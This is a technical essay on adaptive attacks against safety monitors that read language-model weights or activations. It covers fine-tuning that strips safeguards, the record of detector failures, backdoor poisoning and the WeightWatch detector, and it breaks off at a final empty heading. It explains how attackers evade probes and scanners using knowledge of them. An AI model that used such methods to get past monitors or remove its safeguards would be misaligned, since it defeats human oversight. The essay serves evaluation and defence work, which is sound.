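# Adaptive attackers against safety monitors that read a model's weights or activations

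## What the monitors read and what makes an attacker adaptive

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that a developer sets by training. Most developers then train the model further to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or with breaking into a computer network. A user may find a wording that gets past this safeguard, and someone who can retrain the model may remove it. Developers, and companies that use other people's models, therefore add monitors, which are separate programs that look for harmful use or missing safeguards.

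Many monitors read only text. A second language model checks the first one's inputs and outputs, which can be precise but adds cost and delay (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). Other monitors read the model's weights or activations. A weight monitor computes its score from the weights, or uses directions taken from them. An activation monitor computes its score from activations, the vectors of numbers the model produces internally as it processes text. The model has to compute those vectors anyway, so an activation monitor can be very small. Alfano and colleagues built one at Reflection AI with about 350,000 trainable parameters. Running on one extra processor, it reduced the model's output speed by 0.6%.

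Apart from their price, these monitors are appealing because changing what a model computes internally, while keeping the model useful, looks much harder than rewording a request, which anyone can do. It may not stay hard for an attacker who knows exactly what the monitor measures.

### From weights to activations

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by grids of weights (matrices), mixes in information from earlier tokens, applies a few simple non-linear steps and outputs a new vector to the next layer. The vector at a given layer is the activation there. Each new text produces new activations from the same weights.

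Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. For each example, the training program slightly changes each weight to make the wanted answer more likely. After many such steps, a matrix W has become W + ΔW, where ΔW is the weight difference. Multiplying an input vector x by the new matrix gives Wx + ΔWx instead of Wx, and this shift carries into later layers, even for texts that look nothing like the fine-tuning data.

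People often store the change as an adapter, usually a LoRA adapter, in which ΔW is the product of two thin matrices. A full 4,000 × 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, while two matrices of width 8 whose product has the same shape have 64,000 in total. An adapter therefore takes fewer resources to train and is easy to share.

### Why fine-tuning can remove safeguards

Training a model on harmful answers teaches it to give them. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) showed that ordinary, harmless datasets also weaken safeguards, though to a lesser extent. The effect varies between models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public models with the originals they descend from. Eight relatives of a small Llama model from Meta scored on average 4.9 points worse than the original on safety tests, but one of the eight scored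 about 6 points better, and four relatives of a small Qwen model showed no average loss. The Llama average overstates the effect of careless fine-tuning alone, because that group also included deliberately unsafe variants and a version that had never had safety training.

Researchers have offered several compatible explanations. One is that safety training is shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) restates a finding by Qi and colleagues that such training often acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. If a model has learned little more than how to begin a refusal, its safety training is easy to undo.

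*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, based on where safeguards sit among the weights. It starts from an earlier experiment in which deleting 3% of the weights, chosen for their role in safety, destroyed a model's safeguards, while deleting a similar share elsewhere left its capabilities intact. This makes it puzzling that fine-tuning on harmless data damages safeguards. If safety depends on d directions in a space of n dimensions, a random update puts only about d/n of its squared length into them, which is one part in a million for a thousand directions and a billion weights. Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning updates are not random. Training follows a curved path, which under the conditions they set out bends towards the sensitive directions even when it starts at right angles to them. They prove that the loss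 of safety then grows at least with the fourth power of training time early on, so doubling the time multiplies the guaranteed minimum loss by sixteen. The proof treats training as a smooth path and assumes that the starting model is already optimal on the safety behaviour, so it explains a mechanism better than it predicts the result of any particular fine-tune.

The loss also shows up in activations. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), subtracted a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones to get a vector called the refusal direction. Adding this vector made models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports distinct directions for eleven kinds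 of refusal. The directions for safety-related refusals are closer to one another than to those for other refusals, such as refusing to answer an unclear question. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tracked a small group of refusal directions through fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples. As training went on, harmful prompts activated those directions less and less, the directions rotated, and the model complied more often.

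Monitors for altered models rely on results like these, because a detector can look for displaced refusal directions if they always accompany lost safeguards. The experiments show only that the two occurred together in the fine-tunes tested. They don't rule out a model losing its safeguards while its refusal directions stay in place.

### Cosines, probes and a small example

Monitors compare vectors mostly in two ways. Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths:

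cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) and |u| is the length of u. The value ranges from 1, when u and v point in the same direction, to −1, when they point in opposite directions, and is 0 when they are at right angles.

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and outputs a score. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

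score = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w a list of learned weights and b a learned constant. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises a flag. To fit w and b, a developer collects activations from texts already labelled harmful or harmless and adjusts the numbers until the scores separate the two groups. A text has many tokens and so many activations. The basic version in Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, averages the token scores, and more elaborate versions look for the worst stretch, so that a long harmless preamble does not dilute a short harmful request.

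Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses three, with w = (2, −1, 2), b = −3 and a threshold of 2. A harmful request produces the activation (2, 1, 2). Its score is 4 − 1 + 4 − 3 = 4, so the probe flags it. A harmless question on a similar subject produces (1, 2, 2), which scores 2 − 2 + 4 − 3 = 1 and passes. All three vectors have length 3, so the cosine similarity between w and the activation is 7/9, or 0.78, for the harmful request and 4/9, or 0.44, for the harmless question. Doubling the harmful activation to (4, 2, 4) would raise its score from 4 to 11 but leave its cosine similarity at 0.78. This is one reason a probe and a comparison of directions can disagree about the same text.

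Now suppose someone fine-tunes the model, and the weight difference adds (−1, 1, 0) to the activation for the harmful request. The request now produces (1, 2, 2), scores 1 and passes. The old and new activations have a cosine similarity of 8/9, or about 0.89, so a small change in direction was enough to get the request past the probe. The example doesn't show whether the model still refuses the request, or whether it would help to refit the probe by training it again, or resetting its threshold, on the current version of the model. Whether refitting works depends on whether harmful and harmless texts still produce different activations somewhere.

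### Two error rates

The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a monitor that flags everything catches every harmful case. Researchers usually fix the false-positive rate by setting the threshold on harmless data before any attack, then report the detection rate. For example, to allow 1% false positives on a thousand harmless texts, they set the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. The evasion rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor then fails to flag.

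Alfano and colleagues set their probe to flag at most 5% of harmless traces (a trace is the record of a whole session). At that setting, it flagged 93.1% of harmful chunks (a chunk is a single request, action or explanation within a trace). That is a strong result, but a 5% false positive rate is still high for daily use. If one session in a thousand were harmful, a monitor with roughly those rates watching 100,000 sessions would catch 93 of the 100 harmful ones and also flag 4,995 harmless ones. Fewer than two alerts in a hundred would be real. Reflection's harmless traces were deliberately challenging, so ordinary traffic would presumably set off fewer false alarms. Still, developers who put probes into live products worry most about false positives, and Kramár and colleagues gave them the heaviest weight when choosing thresholds.

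When a monitor looks for altered models, each test case is a whole model, so harmless examples are scarcer. A dozen harmless fine-tunes are too few to verify a 1% false-positive rate. What counts as harmless is also less clear, because honest fine-tuning can accidentally damage safeguards. Whether flagging such a model is a false positive depends on whether the monitor is meant to catch attackers or unsafe models in general.

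### What the attacker controls

The most powerful attacker alters an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, and uploads the result. This attacker controls every weight and can use any training method. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models with deliberately removed safeguards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 12,360 related repositories including copies, merged models and datasets. The defender, perhaps the site or a company about to deploy the model, has the full weights and can run the model on any text, but sees the training data only if the uploader publishes it.

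A trusted original often exists for comparison, because most altered models are derived from a well-known release. But the defender has to identify that original, and the uploader's label may be mistaken or deliberately false. So *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner with one check that needs no original and another that compares the model with a stored baseline. Neither check helps when someone runs an altered model at home, because nobody scans it there.

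A customer of a fine-tuning service has less control. The customer supplies the data, but the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the weights normally stay there. The provider has the dataset and both the original and fine-tuned models, knows for certain which original was used, and can monitor the training as it runs. Microsoft, for example, screens a customer's training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set level, then tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. Detecting harmful fine-tuning is hard even with this much access. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), a language model that was given the dataset and could question both models detected 56.2% of harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false-positive rate, without reading weights or activations.

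This situation will soon end at OpenAI, which closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

Everyone else controls only the prompts they send, not the model's weights. The provider sees the prompts, activations and replies, and for comparison it needs activations from traffic known to be harmless or harmful. It has no suspect copy to compare with an original, because the model is its own. Google runs activation probes of this kind on prompts to its Gemini models, and the Reflection AI probe scores both the prompts and the model's output.

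### Adaptive attackers and what they know

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe adaptive attacks as ones "specifically designed to target a given defense", and they circumvented all thirteen of the defences they examined. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can start again with knowledge of the new version.

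*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) follows Tramèr and gives a more precise definition for monitors. An attack is adaptive to a family of monitors, such as all the probes one could train by a given method, if its builder queries some member of that family and uses the score or decision to make or select the attack. An attacker who rewords a prompt after each refusal is adapting to the model, but by this definition may not be adapting to the monitor at all.

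Alfano and colleagues replayed adaptive attacks on their model and estimated that the probe would cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The replayed prompts were fixed in advance and could not be adjusted in response to the probe's scores, so the estimate is evidence about attackers who adapt to the model but not to the probe. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

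The definition of Aremu and colleagues is slightly too narrow for general use, because someone can read a paper about a monitor, see what it fails to measure and plan around it without querying anything. An adaptive attacker, in the broader sense, is one who uses knowledge of the monitor when building the attack. How much knowledge makes a large difference:

- **The method only.** The attacker knows how the defender builds the monitor but has no access to the one in use. The attacker can still build a substitute and practise on that. Aremu and colleagues call this the no-box setting.
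- **The method and queries.** The attacker can also submit cases to the real monitor and see its scores or decisions (black-box access).
- **The full parameters.** The attacker holds the monitor itself, with every weight and threshold (white-box access), and can compute exactly how any change to the attack would change the score.

In practice, these levels overlap. If a scanner follows a published method with no secret or random component, an attacker who knows the method effectively has the parameters, because anyone can build an identical copy. A probe on an openly available model is nearly as exposed, since a second probe trained on similar data tends to find a similar direction. Secret keys are meant to keep the parameters hidden even from an attacker who knows the method. A monitor can also give attackers query access by accident if it visibly cuts off replies, because each cutoff reveals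 a decision that a silent log entry would have kept hidden.

### When an attack counts as a success

An attack on a monitor succeeds only if, for the same model or the same reply, the safeguards are gone, the model is still capable, and the monitor does not flag it at a false-positive rate that the defender fixed beforehand.

Dropping any of these conditions makes attacks look better than they are. It is easy to avoid being flagged by a monitor if the model still refuses. Scrambling the weights would stop the refusals, but it would also destroy the model's other abilities, and a nonsense answer to a dangerous question is harmless. If the threshold can be changed after the attack, either side can claim success. For a user who only sends prompts, the same test applies to a single reply, so the attack succeeds if the model complies, the answer is useful, and the monitor doesn't flag it.

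An attack succeeds only if the model gives a harmful and competent answer and the monitor misses it. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts, the model gives such an answer in 50, and the monitor misses 20 of those. The evasion rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%, while the attacker's overall success rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%. Papers report both figures, and the gap between them is large when attacks that evade the monitor also tend to degrade the model's answers.

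A monitor has a blind spot when it misses a model that nobody built to evade it. Messenger found one in DarkIdol, a public "uncensored" variant of Llama, which passed both of his checks but complied with 97% of the harmful prompts in his test. Nothing suggests that its maker was trying to evade the scanner.

Blind spots and adaptive attacks call for different evidence. Testing a monitor on models collected from the internet measures how well it handles models that people made for their own purposes, and DarkIdol shows that such a test can reveal failures. Passing that test would be weak evidence that the monitor could catch someone who tries a hundred variants and uploads the one with the lowest score. An attack is adaptive when the attacker uses knowledge of the monitor to evade it, whatever the technique. A person who reads Messenger's paper and picks DarkIdol because it passes the scanner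 has therefore mounted an adaptive attack without training anything.

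## How detectors of adversarial examples fared once attackers knew them

Before today's language models existed, researchers were already reading networks' activations to try to catch attacks. They began with image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list.

An adversarial example is an input that is very close to a natural one but that a classifier labels differently. One common measure of distance is the largest change to any pixel, and another is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Many tests use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. People can rarely see such a change, but it can reduce a network's accuracy from 95% to zero.

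Early attempts to make networks label adversarial images correctly mostly failed, so some researchers tried to detect and reject the images instead. Activations looked like a good place to search. If a network labels a slightly altered picture of a cat "truck", it must begin to process the picture as a truck at some layer, and its activations might resemble neither those for real cats nor those for real trucks. Later layers also carry information about what a picture shows, so a simple test should work better there than on raw pixels. The case for putting probes on language models is much the same.

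### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers against attackers who were unaware of the detector, knew only its method, or had its full parameters. None of the ten withstood the fully informed attacker. Because the attacks nearly always succeeded, "protection" here means how much more the attacker had to change the picture. Five methods added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

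Three of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested read internal activations. The closest to a modern probe was a small detection network that Metzen and colleagues attached to the classifier's inner layers. It caught 99% of adversarial examples made with simple attacks. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of examples from a stronger attack that did not try to evade detection, and it also flagged 28% of natural images. An attacker who knew the detector defeated it completely, with changes to the images that were on average a third larger than without the detector but still invisible. Hiding the detector's parameters helped little. In a test on handwritten digits, an attacker who trained a substitute detector on separate data succeeded against the real one 84% of the time, and 98% of the time with somewhat larger changes.

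The first stage of the second activation detector, by Li and Li, reportedly caught 80% of adversarial examples with no false positives. Against the stronger attack, on digits, it caught 62% and flagged 37% of natural images. The third detector, by Feinman and colleagues, compared an image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images that had the same label, and flagged images that looked atypical. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images looked more typical than the originals, so the detector was useless there even against attackers who didn't know about it. It did better on digits, where the attacker had to make changes almost twice as large, enough for people to begin to notice them.

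One detector that read pixels relied on a clear statistical difference between natural and adversarial digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the margins of the images, where natural digits almost always have zeros and the usual attack tools left faint marks. The detector had picked up a side effect of those tools on that dataset, and the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Any monitor fitted to known attacks can fail for the same reason.

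The most successful of the ten detectors ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and flagged images whose label was unstable. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack. They then found a flaw in that attack, and a better one succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could have reported a 60% detection rate against an adaptive attacker. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the images had to be about five times as large as without the detector, though they remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten "not completely broken".

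### Better tests and the same outcome

Most attacks on image classifiers use gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error. A defence can obfuscate the gradients, making them useless to the attacker, without making the network any harder to fool. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and six of those failed completely and one partially. One of the six was a method for detecting adversarial examples, and the network it protected had 5% accuracy on attacked images.

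The other two defences trained the network on adversarial examples. The first kept 47% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and the second kept 15% against attacks that could change each pixel by only half as much. Both figures are far below normal accuracy, but the attacks did not disprove the claims that the designers of the first defence had made.

Designers learned from these failures. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet they circumvented all thirteen defences they examined. This result is more worrying than the earlier ones because almost all of the designers had tried to break their own defences and concluded that they held. Twelve of the thirteen teams later confirmed that the new attacks worked.

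One of the thirteen was a detector based on the assumption that random noise disturbs a network's output more for adversarial images than for natural ones. Its designers claimed a 71.4% detection rate and had tested it against an attack that accounted for the noise. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the detection rate to 0%, below the detector's false-positive rate, so natural images were more likely to set it off than attacked ones.

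Another of the thirteen defences counted as circumvented, though the attack damaged it less. It used a set of detectors that its designers had trained on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers had done everything right and expected the defence to hold. At a 5% false-positive rate, its accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. Giving the attack more computation barely lowered the accuracy further, so 11% and 37% are probably close to the truth. Like the two defences that held up best in 2018, this one included attacks in its training.

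### What counts as a convincing test

Between those two rounds, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) set out rules for testing a defence. Designers should first state what the attacker wants, can do and knows, because nobody can refute a security claim that leaves these open. They should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, an assumption cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. It allows the defender a small secret, such as a key, as long as the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Designers should then try as hard as they can to break their own defence.

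Ordinary testing can't replace that last step, because it measures average behaviour. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker will search for that input. Carlini and Wagner had already asked designers of detectors to report both error rates, including at least the detection rate at 1% false positives.

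The most useful of the 2019 rules is a check on the test itself: an attack given more knowledge should not do worse than one given less. Let A(K) be the set of attacks open to someone with knowledge K, and s(a) the success rate of attack a. The best that this attacker can do is

S(K) = max s(a), over all a in A(K)

An attacker who learns more about a detector can always ignore the extra knowledge, so the highest success rate they could achieve can't fall. Researchers can't compute that rate. They measure the success rate of the best attack they found, which gives only a lower bound. If the measured rate falls when the attacker knows more, the researchers must have missed a better attack.

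Suppose the designers of a monitor report that it catches 90% of attacks by someone who has its parameters, but 70% of attacks by someone who can only query it. The first attacker could also use the second one's attacks, so the true detection rate against the first is at most 70%. It is probably lower, since designers who missed attacks they already had may well have missed others. In image classifiers, this pattern usually comes from an obfuscated gradient, which stops attacks that use gradients but not cruder attacks that don't.

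Giving an attacker more time or allowing larger changes should never make an attack less successful. With unlimited changes, an attack should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the picture with a real one from another class. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each may change by 0.5, the attacker can turn any image plain grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing. Yet in the original evaluation of one of the thirteen defences from 2020, attacks allowed changes this large failed to bring accuracy down to zero on handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues took this as evidence that the attacks were too weak. When they tried random changes a few thousand times under a tighter limit, accuracy fell below 50%.

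Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing stronger and weaker attacks image by image, since an average can hide cases in which only the weaker attack succeeded. They also warn that a worthless defence could pass every item on their checklist. Tramèr and colleagues later argued that no fixed set of attacks is enough to test a defence, because for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

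### Poisoned data and the missing cluster

Adversarial examples target a trained network. The nearest parallel during training is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds altered examples to the training data to create a backdoor. The attacker might add a small pattern to some pictures and label them all "truck". A network trained on this data handles ordinary pictures normally but tends to label any picture with the pattern a truck.

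Several defences assumed that poisoned training images could be detected from their activations. If the poisoned images were labelled "truck", for example, their activations would form one cluster and those of the real trucks another, while every other class would form a single cluster. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, looks for a class whose activations form two clusters, deletes the images in the suspicious cluster and retrains.

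Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that poisoned and clean images formed separate clusters under six earlier attacks, whose designers had no reason to avoid this. The best defence that relied on the separation removed between 96% and 100% of the poisoned images and only 0.2% of the clean ones. Against two new attacks designed to avoid the separation, it removed 7% and 0% of the poisoned images. After the models were retrained on the cleaned data, the backdoor still worked on 69% and 95% of images that carried the trigger.

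The new attacks still had weaknesses. With no defence in place, one of them worked on 76.5% of triggered images, compared with 89% for the older attack it was based on. Both new attacks became easier to detect when the attacker used 1,000 poisoned images instead of 150. Some difference between poisoned and clean activations also remained, visible to anyone who already knew which images were poisoned. But these attackers supplied only a small part of the training data. Qi, Xie and colleagues note that other researchers had already made poisoned and clean activations indistinguishable by assuming an attacker who controls the whole training process. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model has that much control.

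A defender can't just drop assumptions of this kind. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detecting poisoned examples is ill-defined unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. A more practical question for any monitor is how hard it would be for an attacker to violate its assumption.

### Language models repeat the pattern

Against image classifiers, automated attacks that need little compute work better than anything a person could do by hand. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and skilled people regularly do better. Many designers of language-model defences therefore test them with fixed lists of old attack prompts, or with standard attack programs that nobody has adapted to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, consider this worse than how image researchers tested defences a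 decade earlier.

Researchers retested twelve defences against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to obtain harmful content, and prompt injections, in which text planted by an outsider redirects the model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. For one defence, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

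Four of the twelve were detectors that screen text going into or out of the model. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office messages, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also flag a lot of harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence, because they stop unsophisticated attackers. At least three of the four are small classifiers that read text, so their failure is only indirect evidence about monitors that read activations.

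One of the other defences relies on a hidden instruction that the attacker isn't supposed to know. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. Attacks with full knowledge succeeded more often, as the 2019 rule requires, and secrecy lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points in this test.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of defences and tasks, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. People may therefore be able to defeat a language-model monitor that withstands an automated attack.

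### Do the image results carry over?

One can reasonably object to applying this record to monitors of language models. An attacker who fools an image classifier needs only one wrong label, but an attacker who misuses a language model needs a long, competent answer, which the model has to compute from the same activations that the monitor reads. Disguising a dangerous request well enough to get it past the monitor might also leave the model unable to answer it properly. Text is also harder to alter subtly, since an attacker can change a pixel very slightly but has to replace a whole word.

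The point about text does not apply to an attacker who fine-tunes the model, because fine-tuning can change billions of weights by tiny amounts. The point about usefulness is stronger, but some evidence counts against it. The backdoored image networks of Qi, Xie and colleagues kept about 91.5% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 92% for a network trained on clean data. In *One Step to the Side* (2026), Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences meant to make malicious fine-tuning of language models fail, most of which had been tested only against fixed attacks. They retested six, and adaptive attackers defeated all of them, with little loss of general ability in nearly every case. Those defences obstruct fine-tuning and do not monitor its results, so the point about usefulness could still hold for monitors.

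To test whether the need to stay useful protects a monitor, researchers would need to give attackers increasing knowledge of the monitor and measure compliance, answer quality and detection together on the same altered model. The need to stay useful protects the monitor only if answers get steadily worse as detection falls, even for the best-informed attacker. Refitting the monitor would then show whether the attack had removed the signal or only moved it. The attackers should preferably not be the monitor's designers, given how many of the thirteen defences from 2020 had passed their own designers' adaptive tests.

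## WeightWatch: reading new behaviour from weight differences

A defender who downloads a fine-tuned model usually has no examples of the harmful behaviour it might contain. A backdoor may respond only to one odd string that no ordinary user types, so the defender has nothing to train a probe on. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, showed this problem on a model that refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. They looked for the main directions of variation in its activations, a standard way to find groups without labels. The prompts with the trigger did not stand out, even when 100 of them were added to 1,000 real user prompts.

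WeightWatch starts from the weights, which fine-tuning changes whether or not anyone later uses the trigger. The defender needs the fine-tuned model and the original, but not the training data or the large labelled collection needed to train a classifier of adapter weights. WeightWatch takes directions from the difference between the two models' weights, then checks the fine-tuned model's traffic for activations that align unusually well with those directions.

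### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called a singular value. The part multiplies the input vector's component along v by σ and adds the result to the output along u. All the directions have length 1. The input directions are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions. The singular values run from largest to smallest.

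The weight difference with rows (5.28, 2.96) and (6.04, 5.28) is the sum of two parts. The first has strength 10, input direction (0.8, 0.6) and output direction (0.6, 0.8). The second has strength 1, input direction (0.6, −0.8) and output direction (0.8, −0.6). The input (4, 3) lies along the first input direction, and the fine-tune shifts its output by (30, 40), which has length 50. The input (3, −4) has the same length but lies along the second input direction, and its output shifts by (4, −3), which has length 5. This tenfold difference in effect is not apparent from the four entries of the weight difference, which are all of similar size.

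There is some reason to expect a backdoor among the strongest parts of the weight difference. Each training step changes a matrix by an amount that depends on the incoming activations and the error in the model's answer. If the same trigger occurs in many training examples, similar activations recur and the changes build up in the same pattern. Zhong and Raghunathan show that in the extreme case, where a matrix receives one fixed input throughout training, the total change has a single part, however many steps training takes. A backdoor tied to one string is fairly close to that case, unlike a general change of style.

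### From directions to alerts

WeightWatch uses two matrices in each layer, the ones whose output the model adds directly to the vector it passes on. One ends the attention step, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and the other ends the step that processes each token separately. From each weight difference, it keeps the 20 output directions with the largest singular values. A model with 32 layers therefore has 2 × 20 × 32 = 1,280 directions to watch. The monitor works as follows:

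1. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary traffic. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation after that layer.
2. Compute the same similarities for each new input.
3. Flag the input if any token falls outside any of the ranges by more than 0.01.
4. Widen the range to include the new value.

The monitor tracks both ends of the range because the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary. Suppose ordinary traffic gives similarities between −0.12 and 0.15 for some direction, and a trigger produces 0.41. The monitor flags the input, but the range now extends to 0.41, so the same trigger may pass next time. The published detection rates are for a trigger's first use. An operator would have to act on the first alert or keep flagged inputs from widening the range.

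In the model with the secret phrase, one direction from an early layer cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. The direction ranked twelfth by singular value in its matrix, so a monitor that kept only the top ten would have excluded it.

### How many false alarms to expect

The method comes with a bound on false positives. Suppose the monitor has seen n − 1 harmless inputs and another arrives from the same source. For any one direction, each of the n inputs is equally likely to have produced the highest similarity, so the chance that the new one did is 1/n. The chance that it produced the lowest is also 1/n. The new input therefore falls outside that direction's range with probability 2/n. With t directions, the chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances:

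false-positive rate ≤ 2t/n

With 1,280 directions, the bound is 2,560/n, so guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% takes 256,000 samples. Zhong and Raghunathan used far fewer in their backdoor tests. They took 50,000 conversations, two-thirds from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot sessions, and the rest from UltraChat. They set the ranges on the first 90% and measured false positives on the rest. For the 45,000 samples used to set the ranges, the bound is 5.7%.

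The implementation has a weaker guarantee than that. It skips the last three layers, which leaves 1,160 directions, but it keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, which doubles the opportunities for a false alarm. By the same argument, the bound on its false alarm rate is about 10%, and guaranteeing 1% would take 464,000 samples.

The measured false-alarm rates were much lower than the bound, between 0.20% and 1.20% for the thirteen backdoored models in the first version of the paper. The bound is loose because it adds up the chances for all directions, while one strange input probably leaves many ranges at once and counts as a single false alarm. The 0.01 margin also prevents alarms on inputs that fall just outside a range. In a longer run on a million conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples, n, as the theory predicts.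 Zhong and Raghunathan plotted it beside reference curves of 200/n and 500/n, which give 0.4% and 1.1% at 45,000 samples, close to the rates in the backdoor tests.

The bound and these measurements provide little information about traffic unlike the calibration data. In one encouraging check, the backdoored models set off false alarms at most 0.39% of the time on multiple-choice exam questions, which look quite different from chat.

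### Detection by type of fine-tuning

Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Five were in public adapters, and five were in models from a competition whose organisers had planted them by corrupting the human feedback used in reinforcement learning. Zhong and Raghunathan trained the fully fine-tuned models themselves. They also tested three models that had undergone unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove a model's knowledge of a topic.

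| Type of fine-tuning | Models | Completions flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, backdoor | 5 | 100% for four, 66.67% for one | 0.20–0.42% |
| Full fine-tuning, backdoor (first version of the paper) | 3 | 100%, 74.75%, 44.44% | 0.76–1.20% |
| Reinforcement learning, backdoor | 5 | 100% for four, 99.04% for one | 0.50–0.84% |
| Unlearning | 3 | 95.42%, 91.00%, 36.21% | 0.74–1.79% |

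The current version of the paper has nine new fully fine-tuned models with a wider range of trigger words, and its text reports detection rates of 93% to 100% with false-positive rates under 1%. The detection rate can fluctuate while a model is still learning its backdoor. In training snapshots from one of these models, WeightWatch flagged 84% of triggered completions after 100 steps, 65% after 200, and all of them from step 300 on.

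The adapter with a 66.67% detection rate falls outside the claimed range. Its backdoor responds to any one of three strings, two of which are "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan believe the rate is low because these two are common in the calibration conversations, so the calibrated ranges already include the activations they produce. This is plausible, but their follow-up gives it little support. They trained a similar adapter with three strings that hardly anyone would type, and detection rose only to 69.70%. Both percentages fit a test of 99 prompts, in which case the new strings led to three more detections. Something else about having several alternative triggers seems to make a backdoor harder to detect.

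The paper also compares WeightWatch, on the competition models, with a simpler monitor that measures how far activations move between the original and the fine-tuned model. With a false-positive rate of at most 2% on ordinary traffic, the simpler monitor caught 97% of triggered prompts in one model but only 12% in another, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% in all five. The reinforcement learning that planted the backdoor also taught these models to refuse, and both changes moved the activations. The simpler monitor combines both changes into a single distance, whereas WeightWatch can distinguish them because it uses separate directions.

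Results varied more for unlearned topics. WeightWatch flagged 91% of Harry Potter questions for a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of harmful requests for a model trained to break off harmful answers. For a model trained to forget hazardous biology, it flagged only 36% of questions on the subject.

None of these tests involved a model whose safeguards someone had simply removed. The backdoored models were trained to refuse when the trigger was absent, and the model that breaks off harmful answers had gained a safeguard. The results therefore cover only the use of a narrow new behaviour and do not show how well WeightWatch would do on the "uncensored" models that people share most.

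### What the method takes for granted

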